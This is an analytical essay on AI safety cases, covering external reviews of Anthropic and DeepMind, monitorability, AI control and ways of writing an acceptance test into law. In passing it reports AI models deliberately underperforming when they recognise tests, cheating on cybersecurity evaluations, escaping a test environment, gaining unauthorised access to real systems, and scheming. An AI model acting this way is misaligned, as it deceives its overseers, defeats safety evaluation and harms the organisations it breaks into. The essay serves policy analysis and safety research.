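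The February report considered one route to danger and overlooked an easier one. A good reader can find this kind of flaw in the document itself, without secret data. The reviewer rejected the argument without claiming that the system is unsafe, and a regulator would often have to do the same.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only source was the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues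 made small changes to the review's wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

### The finding of November 2026

The next review was much more thorough. Anthropic has set a threshold that Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In the August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

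METR spent 11 weeks on its review, from mid-August to late October. The reviewers saw a private version of the August report, test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. But according to METR's own account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive.

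METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

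METR estimated, using an index that combines many test scores, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was its main estimate. Anthropic had given 1.7 in the technical document for a recent model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. A reader with only the public scores could have done the calculation correctly and still got the lower number.

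This dispute depended heavily on the reviewers' access, unlike the one over the February report, which was about reasoning. The October reviewers might have objected more if they had seen more, but comparing the two reviews of the August report doesn't prove this, because each review looked at a different section and a different question.

METR was at least consistent in discounting weak evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Accepting those guesses would have made METR's finding far more dramatic, but METR gave them very little weight because people had answered without much effort and one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, it had been just as sceptical of a survey that Anthropic used to argue that risk was low.

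Even with all this access, the reviewers were unsure, and would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but were very uncertain about this too. They saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but they were not confident, because their view of the obstacles had changed several times as more detailed information came in, and a reviewer who had stopped a few weeks earlier might have reported something different.

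Most of the reasoning behind METR's review of Anthropic is not public. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it exercised that right. It admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

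Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second group of reviewers in confidence. The 2006 study suggests that a second group would find a good deal that the first one missed. A government regulator could have the power to arrange such a review, whereas METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it.

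McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Although the company was free to ignore the review, he promised that it would publish its own analysis of how fast it was moving and where it stood against its safety policy.

None of this shows how accurate METR's judgements were. Later data could best test its estimate of the speed-up, which is measurable. Its judgement that catastrophic risk was low is much harder to test, and that kind of judgement matters most for a safety-case law. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 systems, each with a one-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, when the legal limit is one in ten million. All 20 approvals are wrong, because each system's risk is 100,000 times the limit. Yet if the systems are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

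## Why frontier AI leaves reviewers with weaker evidence

People who approve aircraft and nuclear reactors also have to judge the risk of disasters too rare to count, but they usually have more evidence. They have tests that their industry accepts, decades of accident reports, and a machine that has a known job and changes slowly after approval. A reviewer of a frontier AI model has much less of all this, and each gap weakens a different part of the safety case.

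### Tests, track records and uses

Aircraft engineers know they have to test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but there is no agreed set of tests that would show an AI model to be safe. At the start of December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not yet published the international standards it wanted other countries to discuss, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

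Without agreed tests, test results support a safety claim only weakly. A bad score shows that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if the test measures the right ability, the model really did badly, and it would do as badly in real use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* checks all three conditions. It finds moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the same claim about actual use, on which DeepMind's conclusion depended.

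Engineers learn much of what can go wrong from past failures, so frontier AI's short record of failures weakens the list of hazards. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search its own past test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

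A developer can also point to the record of its earlier models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used experience with previous models as one reason to think that the current ones were not severely misaligned without its noticing. It also listed as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case an earlier model's good behaviour would be poor evidence about a larger one.

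Frontier AI's open-ended uses make it hard to define what a safety case should cover. A jet engine is built to power an aircraft, but the same AI model may write poetry for one customer and write control software for another. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out that nobody can test every input and context, and that people may use a model in ways the testers never tried. Someone could also combine several models, each safe alone, to cause harm. A safety case for one model would not cover that, even if every statement in it were true.

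Frontier developers' customers have a related problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company would like to base its safety case for the robots partly on one for the agent, but frontier developers do not supply such cases. The developer does not know about the robots and the robot maker does not know much about the model, so neither can easily write the whole argument.

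### Models that may behave differently when tested

An AI model might recognise a test and behave differently, which a steel beam cannot do, so its test results are weaker evidence. Suppose a model too weak to do a dangerous task fails it 99% of the time, and a capable model working at full ability fails 1% of the time. A weak model is then 99 times as likely to fail as a capable one. Now suppose that half of capable models would recognise the test and fail on purpose. Capable models would then fail about half the time, so a weak model would be only about twice as likely to fail. The same failure would be about 50 times weaker as evidence that the model is weak.

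Nobody knows how often frontier models hold back during tests, but it probably happens sometimes. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI found examples of its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming and reasoning about how the testers were judging it. OpenAI added that this did not mean the model routinely deceives people. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini offered no proof that the model had not held back.

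Test scores can also overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats successfully. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that every model AISI checked for cheating on its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. A regulator who relied on raw scores could therefore refuse a safe model as well as approve a dangerous one.

### Why the argument from weakness runs out

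The easiest safety case to write is an inability argument, because a reviewer who accepts that a model is too weak to do great harm does not need to know what it would do if it were stronger. The argument no longer works once a model is capable enough to do such harm.

The argument also gets harder to check before it fails. A rough test is good enough when a model is far below the danger line. Close to the line, a small error can put the model on the wrong side, so the tests have to be most accurate when the argument is about to stop working. For example, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew future models would be close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. Anthropic applied the stricter scrutiny to the next model, Opus 4.6, without arguing about whether it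 had crossed the line, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*. By August the company was saying that its models had not reached a revised threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date, and DeepMind's did not have one. The reviewers noted that DeepMind's documentation for Gemini relied on a safety margin. If a model stayed below an alert level, the company assumed that any models it developed before the next round of tests would stay below the dangerous level. That assumption is reasonable only if progress between tests is too small to cross the margin. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, which is more useful than a date because progress may speed up.

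A safety case can expire even if the model does not change. If a developer gives the model new tools or a longer memory, it may be able to do things it could not do when it was tested. A new group of users might want different things from it. In their hypothetical robot example, Barrett and colleagues worried about the agent growing more capable while the safety case was still supposed to hold. They also worried about code inside robots the company had already sold, which would remain there after the agent was switched off.

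Once a model is strong enough to do harm, a developer usually has to argue that safeguards would prevent it. One common safeguard is a monitor, often a second AI model, which reads an AI agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and blocks dangerous actions. How well this works depends on how well the monitor can tell what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this for AISI in pre-release tests of frontier models, and reported in December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". So the evidence that safeguards work is getting weaker at about the time that developers need it to replace evidence that their models are too weak to do harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly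 understood. A reviewer would therefore struggle to judge how much weaker the evidence has become.

### Whether safety engineering is the wrong model

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison with aircraft and reactors is misleading. Safety engineers mostly deal with machines that are hard to assess because they have a huge number of parts, but the engineers understand each part and can test it. An AI system may be fairly simple from the outside, with one model and some tools, but the model is a black box, and the danger comes from an adversary, which may be the model itself or a person who misuses it. Shlegeris says people have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but that this work is experimental and experts do not generally recommend it.

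Two independent safeguards are much better than one when failures happen by chance, because both will rarely fail at once. This calculation doesn't hold against an adversary, who will look for a situation in which both fail and may need to find it only once.

The people who replied to Shlegeris online mostly accepted that AI is different, but disagreed about what follows. One said that nobody yet has the skill to stop AI systems from becoming adversaries, but that alignment research is supposed to change that. On this view the analogy is useful because it shows how much less confidence people have in AI than in a single aeroplane. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed AIs must be treated as adversaries, and that a safety case could in theory remove the need for this by showing that the model is not an adversary.

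Another reply was that the case for requiring safety cases never depended on the analogy. If companies had to show that risks were acceptably low, they would do more safety research and race each other less. Shlegeris answered that advocates should then stop saying that standard practice supports them, since as far as he knew, industries that face high-stakes adversaries do not work this way. He seems right about this, but it is a limited point. It takes away a precedent for the proposal and leaves open whether the proposal would work. (Richard Ngo had a different worry, that a regulator with this much discretion would be easy to capture.)

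Others argued about what level of risk was realistic. One person thought a safety case could probably reduce the risk to 1 to 5% for very powerful models that remain black boxes. Another doubted that any AI safety case would be as reliable as the physics calculations that showed, before the first atomic test, that the bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. If so, officials would end up weighing a model's benefits against a risk that no argument could rule out. A more hopeful reply was that developers could easily write safety cases for the models of the time, so the requirement would become normal before it began to constrain them.

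### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, take nearly the opposite view and think AI researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. Researchers justify safety cases by citing their success in dangerous industries, but that success came with particular methods, and researchers who leave those methods out lose the justification.

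In one published safety case sketch, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. Other researchers implied that arguments about a company's culture and organisation matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, since a careful organisation may matter most when nobody can see inside the system.

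They want developers to follow the order that safety engineers use: list the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and have a named person accept what remains. For example, a model may contain information about biological weapons because its training data covers biology. The developer cannot remove everything relevant from so much data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, it adds another safeguard, and somebody must then accept the remaining risk. A reviewer would see how the developer dealt with the hazard at each stage instead of relying only on tests of the finished model. This also partly answers Greenblatt's worry that safety cases make researchers argue for a conclusion, because developers would gather the evidence during development, before anyone knew whether it would support release.

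The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly complained that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never accept product tests on their own. But a better method would not supply the missing evidence. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety argument with placeholders for the results, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs. They also expect many numerical methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite a new training method with which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A model that recognised the tests could produce the same improvement.

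Feakins and colleagues also grant part of Shlegeris's point. Engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers, and the paper cites earlier work that found it difficult in practice to move from one to the other. The paper's advice would probably help most with accidents and careless development, and least with a model trying to get past its safeguards.

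### Greenblatt's calculation

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt worked out how much evidence a strict risk limit would require. He considered AI that beats top human experts at practically all intellectual work, and took 0.25% as a rough limit on the chance that a company's AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He then imagined favorable evidence about scheming. The model's design looked reassuring, it behaved well, and experiments in which researchers deliberately create misaligned models suggested that scheming was rare. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance of getting such evidence, and that it might lower his estimate of the probability that the model was scheming to about 3%.

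That is still 12 times the limit:

3% ÷ 0.25% = 12

Greenblatt's 13:1 is the factor by which further evidence would have to shift the odds. Going from 3:97 to 0.25:99.75 requires a factor of about 12.3, which he apparently rounded up.

The remaining reduction could come from AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the company hopelessly uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would lower the risk to 0.3%, still slightly over the limit, and a fourfold reduction would lower it to 0.75%. The risk from scheming would also have to be below the limit, because the limit has to cover thieves who steal the model and insiders who use it to seize power as well. Greenblatt thought that protecting a model against the most capable governments' hackers was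 very difficult, and that no company was likely to manage it within four years.

The calculation assumes that a scheming model will cause a catastrophe unless control prevents it. Some scheming models might fail or do only limited damage, so the necessary reduction may be smaller than twelvefold. The 3% is also one person's judgement, and Greenblatt says that such estimates depend heavily on a person's beliefs before seeing the evidence. A reviewer whose initial estimate was ten times lower would already be near the limit. Two competent reviewers could therefore agree about every test in a safety case and still reach opposite decisions.

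Greenblatt also distinguishes between a model that is probably safe and one that people can show to be safe. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, but the developer could not necessarily prove this in 80% of cases, because the evidence might look much the same whether or not it is. A strict law would then block many harmless models.

He forecast that if companies built this kind of AI within four years, by early 2029, there was less than a 20% chance that they would succeed in making safety cases this strong. He also thought that no company without such a safety case would pause on its own, since a pause might last many years and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He did not think a relatively responsible company should pause in that situation, because it could use its position to reduce the risk from others.

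AI might help with safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic guess was that earlier models could add the equivalent of six years of safety work before the most powerful ones arrived. But about five of those years would come from models that speed up research tenfold, and the developer would first need good reason to believe those models were not sabotaging the work.

The forecast is mainly about what companies would do voluntarily. Greenblatt set aside a pause imposed on every major developer, though he thought governments were unlikely to act strongly enough in the near term. A law requiring adequate safety cases would change the companies' incentives but would not make the evidence easier to find.

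### What developers have produced since

Greenblatt's deadline has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. Developers have become more willing to write down their reasoning, but neither DeepMind in its case for Gemini nor Anthropic in any of its risk reports has come close to arguing that an AI that beats experts at nearly everything is safe.

Anthropic also rewrote its safety framework in 2026. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and relies on a "strong argument" that risks are acceptable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that companies would keep going without a binding promise to stop.

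The August 2026 report shows that Anthropic has moved well beyond the inability argument. The company still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but that is only the first of eight claims. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

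These arguments may share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine both its tests of the current models and what it thinks it learned from earlier ones. Verbal estimates are also hard to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that "very unlikely" meant a 3% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of uncontained misalignment would then be 1.2%, nearly five times Greenblatt's limit. Both 3% and 0.5% seem fair readings of "very unlikely", but at 0.5% the result would be 0.2%, just inside the limit.

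AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 about the risks of stronger models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also wrote that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months. If both statements are right, regulators may soon receive safety cases for models that are too strong for an inability argument and whose developers cannot yet show that anything else will keep them safe.

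## Five ways to write the test of adequacy into law

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and the acceptance test in a safety-case law could be either. Legislators decide in advance what a rule requires, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as "drive safely", leaves that decision to whoever applies it to a particular case.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared what the two cost. A rule is expensive to write, because someone has to work out the right answer for many situations before any of them comes up. A standard is cheap to write but expensive to use, because people have to guess what it demands and an official or judge has to work out the answer each time. Legislators write a law once and people apply it many times, so a rule is more likely to be worth the effort when similar situations come up often:

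number of cases at which a rule pays for itself = extra cost of writing it ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose, with invented figures, that working out a good speed limit costs $1 million more than writing "drive safely", and saves $100 of argument over each speeding ticket. The limit pays for itself after 10,000 tickets. Suppose also that a good list of requirements for AI safety cases costs $20 million more than a general standard, and saves $500,000 on each review. The list pays for itself after 40 cases. If twelve developers each submit two cases a year, they will reach 40 in 20 months, so a list that goes out of date after one year loses money.

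The 40 cases also have to be alike. Under a standard, early decisions can serve as precedents, which gradually turn the standard into something like a rule. But if an official approves a model in March because it is too weak to do harm, that decision gives little guidance on a model in September that is strong enough to do harm.

Kaplow mostly had in mind standards whose content is decided only after people have acted, so people have to guess beforehand what the law requires. Developers face less of this uncertainty under a safety-case law, because the regulator decides before they go ahead, though they may have spent a lot of money on training by then.

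Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. People who complain that rules cover too much or too little are often comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard, but a drafter could write a detailed rule too. This is a fair challenge to the claim that no list written in advance can separate good safety cases from bad ones, because the lists may just be too short. But a drafter has to know what to put in a longer list, and for frontier AI much of that knowledge does not exist yet.

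### Two safety cases for one model

To compare the possible wordings, suppose a developer has trained a dangerous model. With the right software tools and enough attempts, it can take over the control systems of a power grid and cause a blackout that kills more than 1,000 people. Two teams at the company each propose a way to release the model and write a safety case for it.

Case A is 30 pages long. Its authors gave an outside laboratory software tools, eight weeks, and a version of the model without its training to refuse dangerous requests. The laboratory found that the model could carry out the attack, so Case A relies on safeguards rather than on a claim that the model is weak. It proposes to sell access to 200 vetted security companies, with a monitor that checks every session. The laboratory then tried 3,000 times to get help with the attack past these safeguards and never succeeded.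 The last two pages list what the authors do not know. The laboratory worked only in English, and nobody knows how often a criminal would get hold of a vetted company's account.

Case B is 400 pages long and proposes to release the model to the public without a monitor. It has every section that the regulator's guidance mentions, results from all twelve of the industry's usual tests, and signatures from the right managers. The model failed the tests, and Case B concludes that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Nobody lied, but the testers gave the model one attempt at each task and no tools, and real users would not limit themselves in that way.

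Assume that a panel of excellent reviewers with unlimited time would accept Case A despite its gaps and reject Case B. A good acceptance test would produce the same results. Accepting Case B would be a false acceptance, and rejecting Case A would be a false refusal.

| Acceptance test | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of required tests | Fails | Passes |
| A numerical risk limit | Depends on how the law treats uncertainty | Passes unless someone checks the numbers |
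| "Reasonable" or "appropriate" | Passes with a good reviewer | Fails with a good reviewer, may pass by industry custom |
| A process duty | Passes | Passes |
| "To the satisfaction of the regulator" | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |

### What each test lets through

Suppose the law lists the twelve usual tests and sets a maximum score for each. Case B passes, but Case A fails because its testers let the model use tools and make repeated attempts, which pushed its score above the maximum. Under this law, a developer does better by testing badly. Legislators could amend the list to require tools and repeated attempts. Case B would then fail, but so would Case A, because the list makes no allowance for a model that is dangerous but well guarded. A second amendment could add tests of safeguards. The list would then handle both cases correctly, but by then developers would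 be writing safety cases for the next model.

Lists work in some fields. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American biosafety guidance, which sets containment measures for each level of danger, down to where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. People understand fairly well how germs leave a laboratory, and many laboratories handle the same germs, so a detailed list is both possible to write and worth the effort.

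A numerical limit looks more promising because it concerns the outcome, but a safety case can meet the limit by underestimating the risk. Suppose the law allows at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Case B puts the chance that the model can carry out the attack at one in 10,000, and the chance that some member of the public tries in a given year at one in ten. The product is one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. But the model can in fact carry out the attack, so the true risk could be as high as one in ten, which is 1,000 times the limit.

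Case A reports 3,000 failed attempts. A common approximation in statistics divides three by the number of attempts, which gives about 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, as long as real criminals are no better at it than the laboratory's staff. Case A's best guess is a one-in-20 chance of a serious attempt each year, so the annual risk is at most one in 20,000. It acknowledges that the chance of an attempt could be as high as one in five, which would raise that figure to one in 5,000 and break the limit. Case A therefore passes if the law uses the best guess but fails if it uses the pessimistic figure. Case B would still pass under the second rule because it states no uncertainty.

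A stricter limit makes this worse. If the limit were the one-in-ten-million figure from the 2024 sketch, Case A would need 1.5 million failed attempts, using the same guess about how often criminals try. Whoever prepared Case B would only need to write down smaller numbers.

An open word such as "reasonable" lets a reviewer ask how many attempts the model had at each task, reject Case B on the answer, and accept Case A despite its gaps. The word does not make anyone ask, though. If every developer tests with one attempt, Case B is reasonable by the custom of the industry. A developer can also say that better tests would be unreasonably expensive, which is hard to dispute because the developer knows its own costs and the regulator does not. (The FRONTIER Act's phrase "adequate to ensure" is a test of this open kind.)

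It also matters who first decides whether a safety case is reasonable. Schuett and colleagues describe how, when a law states a broad principle, companies interpret it and decide how to comply, and the regulator checks whether their behaviour is consistent with it. If the law has no approval step, the company that wrote Case B will judge its own work reasonable and release the model, and the regulator may learn what the model can do only after a blackout.

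A process duty requires a company to do certain things, such as writing a plan, following it and publishing the results. Both teams did these things, so both cases pass. Publication has some value, because an outsider might read all 400 pages of Case B and notice that the model had only one attempt at each task. But the outsider would have no power to stop the release, and neither would the regulator, because the law requires no particular result.

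The words "to the satisfaction of the regulator" name someone to decide and put the burden on the developer, because an official who is unsure is not satisfied. If the regulator employs a few people who have run such tests themselves, one of them will probably ask about Case B's test settings in the first week. Without them, the regulator will see 400 orderly pages from one team, and from the other a thin document that ends with reasons to refuse it. An official who approved Case A and was unlucky would see that list again in the newspapers. So a weak regulator could easily get both cases wrong. (Wide discretion has other dangers, including regulatory capture.)

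Of the five wordings, only the open word and the regulator's satisfaction can lead to the right decision in both cases without repeated amendment, and neither guarantees it. A legislature can improve on both by adding a number. The law could say that the regulator must be satisfied that the yearly risk is below one in 10,000. Elected politicians would then decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would decide whether a developer had shown that its system met the limit. The regulator would still need to find the mistake in Case B, but could no longer approve a system just because its risk seemed normal for the industry.

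### How fixed measures fail

Many legal rules regulate one thing as a proxy for another. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous example was a rule against vehicles in a park, whose purpose might be quiet, clean air, safety or some mixture of these. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose.

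They borrow the idea from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI to win a boat-racing video game, but rewarded it for scoring points because this was easier to set up than rewarding it for its place in the race. The AI never finished the race, because it could score more by driving in tight circles to collect bonuses, even though it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

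A proxy written into law can cover too much or too little from the day the law passes. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined them so broadly that the law technically covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and pass another with a more detailed definition. A ceiling on test scores in a safety-case law has both faults, since it rejects Case A and accepts Case B.

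Companies also tailor their products to what a rule measures. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips useful for advanced AI. Nvidia modified its leading chips to comply and legally sold the new versions in China until the department tightened the rule, which it announced in October 2023. Volkswagen broke the law when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. AI models may recognise tests without anyone programming them to, so test results could mislead a regulator even when the company is honest.

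Gasser (2026) points out in *AI's Measurement Trap* that AI companies already organise much of their development around tests and safety audits. Measures get worse under that kind of pressure. The usual response is to replace a failed test with a better one. Gasser accepts that this helps, but says it treats each failure as a local technical fault and leaves governments always trying to catch up. Amending the twelve required tests after each bad safety case would be an example of this approach.

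Even a good proxy that nobody tries to cheat can fail as technology improves. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Winter and Bullock think the controls worked well at first. But foreign companies were soon selling computers just as fast, so the limit mostly hurt American exporters, and the government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure.

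By then the measure had stopped making sense. In the late 1990s people learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone with enough permitted computers could exceed any limit the government set. The government kept using the measure until 2006. By Winter and Bullock's count, it had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years. A limit on what a single AI model may do could fail in the same way if people found that several weaker models could exceed it by working together.

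The computing thresholds in current AI laws have a similar weakness. The cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because developers needed less computing power for the same result. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will therefore miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. But such a threshold only determines who has to submit a safety case. If it covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money writing a safety case. When a proxy serves as the acceptance test, the same sort of error leads the government to approve a dangerous model.

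Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators use fewer proxies, write the purpose of a rule into its text, require regular reviews and let agencies update rules quickly. They would not abolish proxies, because they agree that "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is dangerous. A purpose clause would help with Case B. If the law said that the tests are meant to find the most a model can do, a reviewer could reject tests that gave the model only one attempt, but the reviewer would then be making the judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

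Regular reviews can fail too, because agencies often treat them as a formality. Updating rules quickly is hard in the United States, where agencies usually have to publish a draft, take comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final version. The Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait when it closed the gap Nvidia had used, but the fix still came a year late.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking is "often wrong". This is a good reason not to put a list of tests into a statute, because legislators would have to keep replacing it. It is a weaker objection to a standard, which legislators can leave alone while officials apply it to new systems.

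### Regulating the plan, the method or the result

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer offer a useful way to sort these options. They divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and ask at which stage the government steps in. Technology-based regulation tells companies what equipment or methods to use. Performance-based regulation requires a result and lets companies choose how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to control them. Food-safety rules, for example, make a factory identify where its products could become contaminated.

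The best choice depends on what the government can know. If it can measure results, it can require them. If it can't, but companies are alike and it knows which methods work, it can require those methods. Management-based regulation suits cases where results are hard to measure and no single method works for every company. Frontier AI seems to be such a case, because the government can't count catastrophes that have not happened, and nobody knows which safeguards to require for the next model.

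The difference between "performance-based" and "management-based" regulation matters for safety cases, although some scholars, as Schuett and colleagues note, treat both terms as near-synonyms for regulation by broad principle. A numerical risk limit is performance-based, a process duty is management-based, and a law that requires an adequate safety case has elements of both. The company does the planning, as under management-based regulation, but it also has to show that a result will follow. The government cannot measure that result, so it accepts an argument instead, and someone has to judge that argument. By contrast, an inspector with a thermometer can check whether a refrigerator is cold enough without reading the owner's reasoning.

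### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that legislators begin with broad principles, for example that developers must reduce risks to "an acceptable level", and that regulators write more good practice into specific rules as it emerges. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor compliance, perhaps by requiring a safety case before each release and even by stationing officials permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire and train people for this work.

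They wanted some requirements to be specific from the start. A law can already say, for instance, what kinds of information developers must report about their models. But they concluded that legislators, regulators and the bodies that write technical codes all knew too little to fill in the details of a requirement for safety frameworks. The companies had most of the expertise, as well as private information about what the models could do and how well the safeguards worked. They therefore wanted regulators to begin by overseeing the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves.

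The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which they state openly. They assume that:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast;
- many safety practices are new;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' interests differ from the public's;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
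- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The last assumption fits Kaplow's analysis, since a handful of rich companies can afford to work out what a vague law requires. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict of interest between developers and the public could favour rules, because companies can't be trusted to interpret principles, but could also favour principles, because companies would look for ways around rules.

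The argument depends mostly on the claim that judging a safety case is easier than writing rules. Schuett and colleagues call judging "significantly easier", and Case B suggests why. A reviewer who sees that the model had only one attempt can reject the case without knowing how to write complete instructions for testing every future model.

But a task that is easier than a nearly impossible one can still be too hard. The two reviewers in the 2006 study mostly found different flaws, and METR was still unsure of its main estimate after 11 weeks. This doesn't contradict the assumption, because nobody has shown that METR's staff could have written good rules instead. But even if the assumption holds, a regulator could still approve Case B. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators already had, or would soon have, "some of the expertise" they needed, and could ask independent experts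 for the rest.

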